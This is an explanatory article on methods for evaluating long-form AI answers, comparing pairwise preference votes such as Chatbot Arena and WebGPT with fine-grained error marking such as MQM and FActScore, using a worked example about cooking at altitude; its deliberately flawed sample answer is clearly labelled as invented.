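# Pairwise Preference and Fine-Grained Error Annotation in Evaluating Long-Form Answers

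## Long-form answers and two ways to judge them

Long-form question answering is the task of answering an open question in several sentences or more, usually because the question calls for an explanation rather than a single name, date or figure. An example is "Why do people go bald on top of the head and not at the sides?" Much of the research concerns answers by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of it also takes its questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people answer strangers' questions in plain terms.

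Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as long-form question answering. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) lists six earlier descriptions that do not match and proposes a stricter one. It defines a long-form question as one that expresses a single, well-defined need for information and whose answer takes several detailed sentences and rests on facts and reasoning. This excludes requests for advice, opinions or recommendations. Five annotators (people who label or judge texts for a study) sorted questions using this definition and reached only moderate agreement. In practice, long-form answers range from ELI5 answers of about a hundred words to reports by "deep research" systems, which search the web or the scientific literature and write up what they find. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read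 and rank each set of three such reports.

Unlike a short factual answer, a long answer can't be graded against an answer key, because good answers to the same question need not resemble each other. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) compared answers that different people had written to the same question. Pairs of ELI5 answers, which were written by Reddit users, averaged 16.9 on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 100. Pairs in their own dataset, where trained writers worked from a shared list of facts, averaged 49.6, still well short of identical wording. The comparison probably overstates the difference a little, since Reddit users can read the answers already posted and may want to add something different, as Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) point out in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*.

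Long answers are also rarely good or bad throughout. The same answer can contain several true sentences, a false one and a digression, and still leave out something the reader needed. Krishna and colleagues interviewed the people who had compared answers for them, mostly computer science graduate students, who said the hardest cases were answers that were partly correct and otherwise repeated or contradicted themselves. Many interviewees also did not know the topic well enough to tell whether an answer was right.

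### Why word overlap failed

Early work got around human graders by counting shared words. ROUGE, a family of scores from research on summarization, compares a text with a reference text that a person wrote. The variant ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Krishna and colleagues built a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard on this score, and then checked what the score was worth. On a set of ELI5 questions they got these values:

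| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Answers by RAG, a system that looks up documents | 16.1 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| Answers by BART + DPR, another such system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Answers by Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Copying out the question scored higher than two working systems. The new system also scored higher than the human answers, although people who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time, with ties making up the rest. A copied question scores well because it contains many of the names and nouns that a good answer also contains. Longer texts also score higher, while a correct paraphrase gets little credit. Krishna and colleagues concluded that people have to do the judging, even though they find it difficult,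 which leaves open what to ask them.

### The mountain example

A complete answer to the question "Why does food take longer to cook on a high mountain?" has to make three points.

1. Air pressure is lower at altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature.
2. Food in boiling water therefore cooks at a lower temperature, which takes longer.
3. Turning up the heat does not make up for this, because water in an open pot gets no hotter than its boiling point.

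Here are two answers.

> **Answer A.** Cooking in the mountains takes longer because the lower air pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature than at sea level. At 7,500 feet, for example, it boils at about 180 °F instead of 212 °F. Pasta, beans or eggs therefore cook in cooler water and need more time to soften or set. Turning up the flame does not speed this up, because water in an open pot cannot get hotter than its boiling point. It only makes the water boil away faster. Ovens have the same problem, and one set to 350 °F runs noticeably cooler in the mountains than at the coast. It helps to allow extra time, since an egg that takes three minutes at sea level may need five at 5,000 feet.

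> **Answer B.** Air pressure is lower on a high mountain, so water boils at a lower temperature. The boiling point drops by a little under 1 °F for every 500 feet of height. Food in boiling water cooks at that lower temperature, so it takes longer than at sea level.

Both answers are invented, but the facts behind them come from the US Department of Agriculture's *High Altitude Cooking* and Colorado State University Extension's *High Elevation Food Preparation Guide*. Answer A makes all three points in eight readable sentences, but two of them are false. In fact, water at 7,500 feet boils at about 198 °F, and altitude does not change the temperature of an oven. Answer B has five plain sentences, all true, but makes only the first two points and leaves out turning up the heat. An annotator could use Answer B to catch the wrong boiling point, since fifteen steps of just under 1 °F add up to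 less than 15 °F, not 32 °F. But the annotator would have to do some arithmetic and have a reason to suspect the number.

Now suppose that three annotators compare the answers. Two prefer A and one prefers B.

### What the annotator does

In pairwise preference, an annotator reads a question and two answers, then picks the answer that is better overall. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, including biology and law. Besides choosing an answer, each expert noted whether the decision was difficult and wrote a paragraph to justify it. The whole task took 15 to 30 minutes per question. Other studies change the format. Krishna and colleagues allowed ties, and Hwang and colleagues had experts award gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports at a time.

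Instructions about what "better" means also vary. Hwang and colleagues told their experts to follow their own preference. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, told their workers to base the choice on all the errors they could find, without marking any. The recorded choice doesn't show whether an annotator looked carefully for errors. For the mountain pair, the three recorded choices are A, A and B. Unless the annotators wrote down their reasons, nobody can tell whether the third chose B because they knew about ovens or because they prefer short answers.

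Fine-grained error annotation asks the annotator to mark the parts of an answer that are wrong, the error spans, and to give each error a type. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, took the idea from machine translation, where researchers already worked this way. Their experts read a question with two answers, one from Reddit and one by OpenAI's model GPT-4. They highlighted each faulty phrase, sentence or longer passage, assigned it a type and explained the problem in their own words. There were five types:

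- a false assumption in the question itself
- a factual error
- irrelevant material
- incompleteness, where the answer does not address everything the question asks
- unhelpful references, a type that also takes in bad examples and analogies

The experts also stated which answer they preferred, so this dataset holds both kinds of judgement on the same answers.

For Answer A, the annotator highlights the sentence about 180 °F and the sentence about ovens, and labels both as factual errors. Answer B is harder to annotate because its fault is a missing point, which has no text to highlight. For missing points, Sachdeva and colleagues had their experts highlight a part of the answer that fell short. Wu and colleagues define an error span as a category with a start and an end, but they count missing information only against the answer as a whole. Their workers then marked the missing facts in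 the source passages that came with the question.

The error marks alone don't settle which of two close answers wins, because someone has to choose how much weight each type of error gets. Sachdeva and colleagues score each error type as 1 minus the share of sentences with that error, then add the scores. Answer A gets 0.75 for factuality, with two of its eight sentences wrong, and 1 for completeness. Answer B gets 1 for factuality and, if the annotator assigns the missing point to one of its five sentences, 0.8 for completeness. B wins by 1.8 to 1.75, but A would win if completeness counted a third more. Sachdeva and colleagues also add in the expert's overall preference, which would decide this case on its own.

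### Where the two tasks sit

Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, sort human evaluations of long answers along two lines. A judgement is relative if the annotator compares answers, and absolute if the annotator scores one answer on its own. It is overall if it covers the answer as a whole, and multi-aspect if it takes one quality at a time. With the mountain answers filled in, the grid looks like this:

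| | Overall | By aspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative** | Which answer is better, A or B? | Which is more accurate? Which covers more of the question? |
| **Absolute** | How acceptable is A, from 0 to 3? | How accurate is A, from 0 to 3? Does it give too little information, enough, or too much? |

Pairwise preference belongs in the top left cell. The bottom row holds whole-answer ratings on the left and aspect ratings on the right. A relative judgement doesn't measure how good either answer is, so the winner may still be poor. An overall judgement doesn't show what drove it. Aspect ratings do, but they need a list of aspects for each task, and Kamoda and colleagues think a complete list is hard to design. They collected judgements of all four kinds on 1,200 answers to 300 ELI5 questions and used the aspect ratings to predict the overall one. Factuality was the best predictor.

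Error annotation extends the approach in the bottom right cell from scoring aspects to locating errors. A score of 2 out of 3 for accuracy shows that the annotator found something wrong in Answer A, but highlighting the oven sentence shows which claim the annotator disputes, so others can test it with an oven thermometer at high altitude.

Pairwise preference and error annotation differ in three ways. Pairwise preference compares two answers as wholes without locating errors, while error annotation judges each answer on its own, sorts its errors by type and marks the words where they occur. If a study finds that error annotation does better, any of these differences could be the reason. Separating them requires a study that also tests aspect ratings or whole-answer ratings, which share some features with each method.

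### Three meanings of "reliable"

People on both sides call their method the more reliable one, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

People who call annotations reliable often mean that the annotators agree. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, describe the basic assumption behind agreement studies as the idea that data are reliable if the annotators can be shown to agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, it can be averaged over all pairs. Two of the three annotators who judged the mountain answers preferred A, so there was a majority for A, but only one of the three pairs agreed, which gives an agreement of one in three.

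Percentage agreement can make annotators look more reliable than they are, because some matches happen by luck. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that this problem is worst when one label is much more common than the others. For example, the experts of Sachdeva and colleagues preferred the GPT-4 answer about 81% of the time. Two annotators who picked it at that rate without reading the answers would agree on about 69% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure of chance-corrected agreement, accounts for this. As *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) explains, the agreement expected by luck is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most that was possible above it. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck. In the GPT-4 case, annotators who matched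 on 80% of the pairs would have a kappa of about 0.36.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. The two who chose Answer A may both have believed the sentence about ovens. Whether annotators are right is a much clearer question for some judgements than for others. Water boils at 198 °F at 7,500 feet, whatever the annotators think. Completeness is less clear-cut, since someone had to decide that the point about turning up the heat belongs on the list. An overall preference may have no right answer. Someone with a pot on the stove might sensibly choose A despite its errors, while someone about to roast a chicken would do better with B. Xu and colleagues say that when two of their experts disagreed, neither had necessarily failed to evaluate the answers properly, because they valued different qualities.

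Developers often care about neither of these, because they have two systems and want to know which is better. For them, a reliable method is one that ranks systems correctly. Hwang and colleagues separate agreement on single answers from agreement on scores averaged over all of a system's answers. A method can be poor at the answer level and good at the system level, because careless errors in both directions cancel out over a few hundred questions. Averaging does not remove a bias that the annotators share. If most of them favour the fuller, smoother answer and overlook its false claims, collecting more judgements will only make it look more certain that a system that writes like Answer A is better.

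## The case for asking which answer is better

An annotator who scores an answer's accuracy from 0 to 3 needs some idea of what a 2 looks like. Two annotators may have different ideas, and one annotator's idea may shift over a day of scoring. Choosing the better of two answers requires no such scale, because the annotator can compare them directly.

Hwang and colleagues begin by defending pairwise comparison, though they later find limits to it. They argue that people already make decisions by comparing things, and that annotators don't have to learn a definition for each criterion and apply it consistently. A question that calls for a long research report has no single correct answer, so an absolute score has no fixed standard behind it. Comparison can also reveal differences that a fixed scale is too coarse to capture, since two reports may both score a 2 even though every reader prefers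 the same one.

Comparisons are also quick to make. When the experts in that study also judged relevance, coverage and citations, they took 90 minutes per set of three reports, about twice as long as for ranking alone, though the extra judgements did provide more information. Some preferences take researchers almost no effort to collect. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million judgements on pairs of long answers entirely from existing collections. One of these draws on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and treats a comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one.

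Comparing long answers is still not easy, and the graduate students who did it for Krishna and colleagues found it hard. Jahan and colleagues call comparison less demanding than scoring, but they are talking about automatic evaluators.

### Steadier than scores

The best evidence that comparisons are more stable than absolute judgements comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The last option is an absolute judgement, so the site collects both kinds of judgement from the same people about the same answers.

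Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise remained after they controlled for prompt types and website changes, and it also appeared when they compared individual voters over time. The voters had become harder to satisfy. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend.

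Preferences were less stable in 2023, when there were few votes and the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points before levelling off. Absolute judgements can also be corrected for drift. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Neither stability nor agreement shows that a preference is sound, but the study does support the claim that researchers can pool comparisons from different months more safely than scores.

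### Qualities nobody listed

An error scheme covers only the faults its designers listed. The five error types that Sachdeva and colleagues used do not include explanations that are too technical for the person who asked or that present their points in a confusing order. An annotator who chooses the better answer can take both faults into account even if no one has listed them.

Error marks also record only what is wrong. The last sentence of Answer A, about an egg that needs five minutes instead of three, is useful to a cook. Annotators can give credit for it when they compare the answers, but not when they mark errors.

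Pairwise comparison also lets the annotator weigh an answer's faults against its merits for the particular question. The annotator can treat a wrong oven temperature as serious if the question is about baking and minor if it is about boiling eggs. With a scoring rule, researchers usually fix the weights in advance for every question. Under the rule of Sachdeva and colleagues, whether A or B scored higher depended on the weight given to completeness.

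This argument is strongest when the annotator is the person who wanted the answer, as on Chatbot Arena, where voters write their own prompts. A hired annotator has to guess what the asker cared about. An annotator who is free to consider anything may also be swayed by bold type or length.

### From votes to a ranking

A pile of votes becomes a ranking through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single number for its strength. If system A has strength a and system B has strength b, the chance that an annotator prefers A's answer is

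P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Equal strengths give 50%. To go from a win rate to a strength gap, divide the share of wins by the share of losses and take the natural logarithm. If people prefer A's answers 70% of the time, 0.7 divided by 0.3 is 2.33, and its logarithm is 0.85. So a − b = 0.85.

Leaderboards usually convert Bradley–Terry strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One unit of Bradley–Terry strength is about 174 Elo points, so a 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 147 points.

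The model can also rank systems that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the gaps between their scores add up to 1.69, and A should beat C about 84% of the time. A leaderboard with hundreds of systems therefore doesn't need votes on every pair. However, the model assumes that all the systems can be placed on a single scale. If people prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its completeness and C to A for its clarity, no three scores can reproduce their choices.

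In practice, a computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. *SciArena* (2025) does this for a leaderboard of answers based on the scientific literature, using a logistic regression to predict who won each vote. Each vote becomes a row of data with a 1 for the model shown first, a −1 for the model shown second and a 0 for every other model. The regression can't handle ties directly, so the platform enters every vote twice and counts a tie once as a win for each side. It repeats the calculation on 100 random resamples of the votes to see how much the ratings vary. Chess-style Elo updates the ratings after every match, so its results can depend on the order of the matches. The regression avoids this by using all the votes at once.

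The result is purely relative, because adding the same amount to both strengths multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, which cancels out. Suppose the developers of systems A and B both fix their false claims about boiling points, and people still prefer A's answers 70% of the time. The gap stays at 147 points, although both systems are now more accurate. It would also have stayed the same if both had become less accurate and people still preferred A's answers as often.

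Chen and colleagues calculate that the average model on Chatbot Arena gained 245 Elo points between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model from the end of that period would win about 78% of its votes against one from the start. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6% of the time) as at the start (19.4%). The ratings show that the newer models were better than the older ones, but they can't show how often people found the answers good enough.

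### WebGPT

WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that could search the web through a text-only browser, is the standard example of using pairwise preference to evaluate long-form question answering. Its developers, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), made human comparisons their main measure because Krishna and colleagues had shown that ROUGE-L was not meaningful for this task. They required the system to quote passages from the pages it visited so annotators could check an answer against its sources instead of researching the topic themselves.

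The team hired 56 contractors, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree, to write example answers and compare pairs of answers. Each comparison took about ten minutes. In the full procedure, the contractor read each answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was. The contractor then compared the two answers on several points before giving an overall verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". For most of the project, everything before the overall verdict was optional in nine out of ten comparisons.

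The instructions left the verdict to the contractor's judgement but gave a rough order of priority:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it adds other helpful information
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
5. how much irrelevant material it contains

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Under these priorities, Answer B should beat Answer A, because no reliable reference would support the sentence about ovens. So the contractors couldn't weigh things entirely as they liked. They agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a comparison counted as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie.

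Nakano and colleagues then ran two evaluations, counting ties as half a win in both. In the first, the contractors compared WebGPT's answers with answers that people had written using the same browser, both with references. They preferred WebGPT's answer 56% of the time. In the second, new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on ELI5. The team removed WebGPT's references because Reddit answers rarely cite anything. They asked the contractors which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would be more helpful to the person who asked, and told them to check doubtful claims with a search engine. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time. Counted the same way, the system of Krishna and colleagues had been preferred to Reddit answers 23% of the time.

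In Elo terms, the two results are leads of about 42 and 139 points. Bradley–Terry gaps can be subtracted from each other only when the judging stays the same. Here, different judges applied different criteria, with references in one case and without them in the other, so the 97-point difference does not show that the people using the browser beat Reddit by that much.

Nakano and colleagues trust the 56% figure more. They point out that answers without references are hard to fact-check, that people can recognize WebGPT's answers by their style when comparing them with Reddit posts, and that many ELI5 questions get only a few low-effort answers. They also say that minimal instructions make it harder to know what criteria people used, though the method's appeal is that nobody has to spell out the criteria.

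The 56% figure has its own weakness, because WebGPT had in effect been tuned to the tastes of these judges. For each question, it wrote 64 answers and submitted the one that a reward model scored highest, and the team had trained that model on about 16,000 earlier comparisons. The people WebGPT competed against had similar instructions but no such tuning.

### Public leaderboards

Most votes of this kind now come from the public. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, launched Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) in May 2023. In its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS argued that existing benchmarks did not work well for open-ended questions and said it wanted a system that could rank all models in a single order.

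On 22 November 2026, the site's main text leaderboard ranked 427 models on 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). The top two models were rated 1,527 and 1,520. A gap of 7 points means people would prefer the leader's answer about 51% of the time, an advantage almost nobody would notice in use. For this reason, LMArena began to report a range of possible ranks for each model as well as a single rank. Under Arena's policy of April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear. The site counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

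Much of the work since the launch has gone into removing unwanted influences from the ranking. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) added the length of the answers and the number of headings, bold passages and lists to the Bradley–Terry regression, to estimate how far each sways voters and separate that from the strength of the model. The correction doesn't carry over from one task to another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site went back to plain Bradley–Terry for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after finding that style affected votes differently there. That leaderboard ranks systems that look things up, so it is probably the closest of Arena's rankings to long-form question answering with references. In May 2026 the site started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and had to correct for voters' bias towards the answer on the left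 and towards models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

Private testing is one problem that statistics can't fix. Developers can test several unreleased versions on the site under code names, and only a version they release gets a public rating. If a developer tries ten versions and releases the one with the best score, part of that score is likely to be luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* objects to this practice.

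Arena no longer relies on preference alone. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. That ranking also uses what people do with the results, such as whether they download a file or have to ask again.

### A verdict without a reason

The obvious objection is that a vote doesn't record why the voter chose an answer or where any errors are. The three votes on the mountain answers would add two wins for A and one for B. The developer of system A wouldn't learn from them, or from a million more like them, that the system is wrong about ovens.

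Supporters usually reply that researchers can ask annotators for more than a vote. Xu and colleagues had annotators justify their choices in writing, though annotators can only explain what they noticed. Nakano and colleagues asked for separate comparisons of accuracy, coherence and usefulness. If annotators find A more useful and B more accurate, the developer knows what kind of fault to look for in A, but not which of its eight sentences to fix. Separate comparisons also bring back the list of criteria that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

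Style control is a third way, because it recovers some of the reasons for voters' preferences from their votes. It works for anything a program can count, such as headings, but false claims are hard to count unless someone has already marked them.

The WebGPT contractors marked claims at least some of the time, but Nakano and colleagues used only the final verdicts to train their reward model. They also tried training it on some of the other annotations, which did not make it significantly better at predicting which answer people would prefer. This result could support pairwise preference by suggesting that the verdict already contains most of what the marks would add, but the test measured only how well the model predicted verdicts. If a contractor marked a false claim in an answer and chose that answer anyway, the mark would not have helped the model predict the choice.

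## The case for marking each error

Other people can check a marked error but not an overall preference, and supporters of error annotation base their case on this difference. If a WebGPT contractor marked a false claim in an answer but chose that answer anyway, others could check only whether the claim was false. A narrow question such as "Is this sentence true?" often has an answer that doesn't depend on taste, so a third person can find out who is right when two annotators disagree. Developers can also use the marks to see what to repair, for example when a sentence on ovens is highlighted and labelled "factual error".

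Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) argue in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that anyone who ranks translations relies on the errors and flaws they have noticed, whether or not they write them down. If annotators do write them down, researchers can later use the same marks to compute different scores for different purposes. For example, they could make the oven error count more for bakers without a new round of annotation, which they couldn't do with preference votes alone.

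### The translation precedent

Machine translation researchers adopted error marking late. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition between translation systems. Its judges graded translations in 2006, ranked them against each other from 2008 to 2016, and in 2017 began scoring them from 0 to 100. Meanwhile, two EU projects developed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of translation errors from which researchers choose the types they need.

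Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to English-to-German and Chinese-to-English news translations from the 2020 competition. Each text had ten versions. People produced three of the German versions and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest. Professional translators read each version in the context of its document, highlighted the errors and gave each error a type and a severity. Six translators worked on each language pair, and three of them judged each segment, which was one or more sentences long.

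A major error, one that could mislead the reader, added five points. A minor error added one point, or a tenth of a point if it was only punctuation. A segment too garbled to annotate scored 25. A system's score was its average per segment, so lower was better.

The team compared the results with WMT's original ratings and with two new sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, one from crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) and one from other professional translators. These are the ranks for English to German:

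| Translation | WMT ratings | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

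WMT's judges had ranked Human P last, below every machine translation, but translators who looked for errors in it found few. Linguists had written it by rewording an existing translation as heavily as they could. The Chinese results changed even more. WMT's crowd workers had ranked a system by the company DiDi second of nine versions and a human translation last, and error marking swapped the two.

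The fourth column of the table shows that most of the change in ranking didn't come from marking errors. Professionals who only gave a score from 0 to 6 produced nearly the same ranking as error marking did, with one pair of neighbours swapped, and for Chinese they produced the same order with one tie. Having professionals do the judging probably mattered more, at least for Chinese, where the crowd workers' new ratings were also far from the professionals' order. WMT's crowd workers had also compared the translations with a human translation instead of the Chinese original. None of the four methods was a pairwise comparison, so the study can't show that marking errors works better than asking judges which of two texts is better.

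Freitag and colleagues claim that error marking has an advantage when systems are close. Their example is DiDi and Tencent, two systems that were 0.04 apart on the professionals' 0 to 6 scale and 0.29 apart in error points. These gaps can't be compared directly because the scales differ. All the machine systems for Chinese spanned 0.14 points on the 0 to 6 scale and 0.82 error points, so the gap between DiDi and Tencent was a bit more than a quarter of the range on the first scale and a bit more than a third on the second.

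The evidence that marking errors shows what to repair is much better. In German, the machines lost 4.3 times as many points for mistranslations as human translators A and B did. Tohoku's system made the fewest accuracy errors of any machine, and eTranslation's was the most fluent but did worse on accuracy, so the two teams had different problems to fix. In the Chinese texts, the human translators lost more points for omissions than the machines did, although their translations were better overall. An overall rating, such as 4 out of 6, would not have shown these differences in the types of error.

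*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes MQM as the state of the art and the method WMT currently uses.

### Designing a scheme for answers

Annotators who mark errors in a translation can compare it with the original text, and most serious errors are mismatches between the two. An answer to "Why does food take longer to cook on a high mountain?" has no original, so researchers who borrow the method for long answers have to decide what annotators mark and what they check it against.

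Annotators can highlight any stretch of text, as they did in the study by Sachdeva and colleagues. On average across the error types, about 35% of the experts' marks covered a phrase, 40% a sentence and 25% something longer. Free highlighting shows exactly where the fault is, but two annotators who notice the same fault may start and stop in different places. Wu and colleagues found little agreement on exact boundaries, so they used whole sentences as the unit for factual errors and parts of sentences, split at commas and semicolons, for irrelevant or repetitive material. With fixed units, a single mark can cover both true and false claims. In Answer A, the sentence containing the 180 °F error also gives the correct boiling point at sea level.

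An annotation scheme also needs error types, and rules for faults that fit more than one. In the translation study, annotators who found several errors in the same words recorded only the most severe. Wu and colleagues had their workers check facts only in text they hadn't already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Under that rule, a worker who thinks ovens are off topic marks the oven sentence as irrelevant and doesn't check whether it is true. If the sentence is also false, the developer learns that the system strays off topic but not that it is wrong about ovens.

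Severity ratings are optional, and Sachdeva and colleagues did not use them. The two errors in Answer A show what they could add. The wrong boiling point exaggerates a real effect, but believing it doesn't change how long the pasta takes to cook. The oven sentence describes an effect that doesn't exist and could make a baker distrust a working thermostat. One annotator might call the first error minor and the second major, which would deduct one point and five points respectively under the translation weights. Another might call both major. Severity depends on what a reader will do with the answer, so rating it brings back some of the personal judgement that narrow questions were supposed to remove. Freitag and colleagues left out a third level, "critical", because they expected annotators to apply it too subjectively.

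What counts as a factual error depends on the evidence used to check it. Wu and colleagues gave workers a set of passages with each question and counted a statement as an error if the passages contradicted it or weren't enough to verify it. The experts hired by Sachdeva and colleagues relied on their own knowledge and on sources they found themselves, which they were encouraged to cite. One expert marked as an error the statement that uranium is a fairly rare element, citing the World Nuclear Association to show that it isn't. A citation like this makes the mark easy for someone else to check, but an expert who believes a false statement has no reason to look it up.

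Researchers also choose whether annotators see one text at a time or two. According to Song and colleagues, translators who saw two translations side by side noticed subtle errors that they had missed when they saw only one. Annotators can therefore mark each error and still get the main advantage of comparison.

Finally, researchers have to turn the marks into a score. In translation, they can add up error points per segment, because every system translates the same text and none gains by writing more. But answers vary in length, and a simple count penalizes longer ones because they have more sentences that could contain errors. Researchers therefore usually calculate the share of the answer that is correct.

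### Checking claim by claim

The best-known way to calculate that share is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed for biographies written by language models. They scored individual claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their data mixed supported and unsupported information.

They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web. A language model split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, and annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then labelled each claim as irrelevant, supported by Wikipedia or not supported. The score of one answer is

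FActScore = number of supported claims / number of all claims

and a system's score is the average over all the answers it gave. Refusals don't count. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

On the 10% of the data that two annotators labelled, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. This supports the idea that narrow questions have clear answers, but Min and colleagues had chosen biographies partly for that reason. Their method rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, repeats:

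- Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
- Every claim is equally important.
- Pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

The first assumption fits claims about boiling points well, but it fits badly with "Why is it taboo to talk about people's wages?", an ELI5 question from the study by Sachdeva and colleagues. The second assumption fits few answers, because under it a wrong date of death and a wrong middle name count the same.

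A claim marked "not supported" can still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. For 13 of them, one sentence in Wikipedia was enough to contradict the claim. They classed another seven as errors only after reading whole pages, often reasoning that Wikipedia would have mentioned the fact if it were true. Five were subjective, one was irrelevant, one exposed an inconsistency in Wikipedia, and three were annotators' mistakes.

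Their results count irrelevant claims as failures. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and 14.8% of its claims were irrelevant. Excluding these claims would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%, and its lead over ChatGPT from 13 points to about 21. Developers can calculate this because the annotators recorded irrelevant and unsupported claims separately.

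The marks also showed patterns that don't appear in an overall verdict. All three systems made more errors later in their answers. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's citations accompanied 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so they were no sign of accuracy.

Answer A, split into claims, looks like this:

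1. Lower air pressure in the mountains makes water boil at a lower temperature.
2. At 7,500 feet, water boils at about 180 °F. (False)
3. Pasta, beans and eggs therefore cook in cooler water.
4. They need more time to soften or set.
5. Turning up the flame does not speed up the cooking.
6. It makes the water boil away faster.
7. Ovens run cooler in the mountains. (False)
8. An egg that takes three minutes at sea level may need five at 5,000 feet.

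Six of A's eight claims are true, so A scores 75%. Answer B claims that the air pressure is lower, that water boils at a lower temperature, that the boiling point drops at a stated rate, that food cooks at the lower temperature, and that this takes longer. All five claims are true, so B scores 100%.

A's score depends on how the answer is split into claims. Someone who also counted the lower air pressure, the boiling point at sea level and the limit on the temperature of an open pot as separate claims would get nine out of eleven, or 82%, for the same two mistakes. Padding A with eight more true claims about mountains would also raise its original score to 88%, with both errors still in place.

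### Faults with nothing to highlight

B's perfect score doesn't reflect its omission of the point about turning up the heat, because a missing claim can't be checked. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England whose claims are mostly supported. It covers her exclusion from the line of succession but doesn't explain how she was restored to it and became queen. They warn that a system can raise its FActScore by writing less or refusing more often, and recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals alongside the score.

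In translation, an annotator can mark an omission by highlighting the words in the original that the translator left out. The source passages that Wu and colleagues supplied let annotators mark omissions from answers in the same way. Without such passages, annotators can mark only the answer.

The experts hired by Sachdeva and colleagues could highlight a part that lacked detail, and could also label the whole answer incomplete if it left out relevant information. One question was about the pros and cons of buying a house with a mortgage versus cash. GPT-4 explained the advantages of each in eight fluent sentences. The expert labelled the answer incomplete because it left out the disadvantages, such as interest, fees and the risk of losing the house.

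This mark is useful but harder to check than the one about uranium. GPT-4 had said that people who pay cash save on interest, and a generous annotator might think that was enough. The label also gives little indication of how much is missing. When the team later trained a model to detect incomplete answers, they applied each whole-answer label to every sentence, so all eight sentences about mortgages were marked incomplete.

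A list of required points avoids this. Someone writes down what a complete answer has to contain, and annotators check which points are there. With the three points for the mountain question, and the claims from above, the scores are:

| | Factuality | Completeness |
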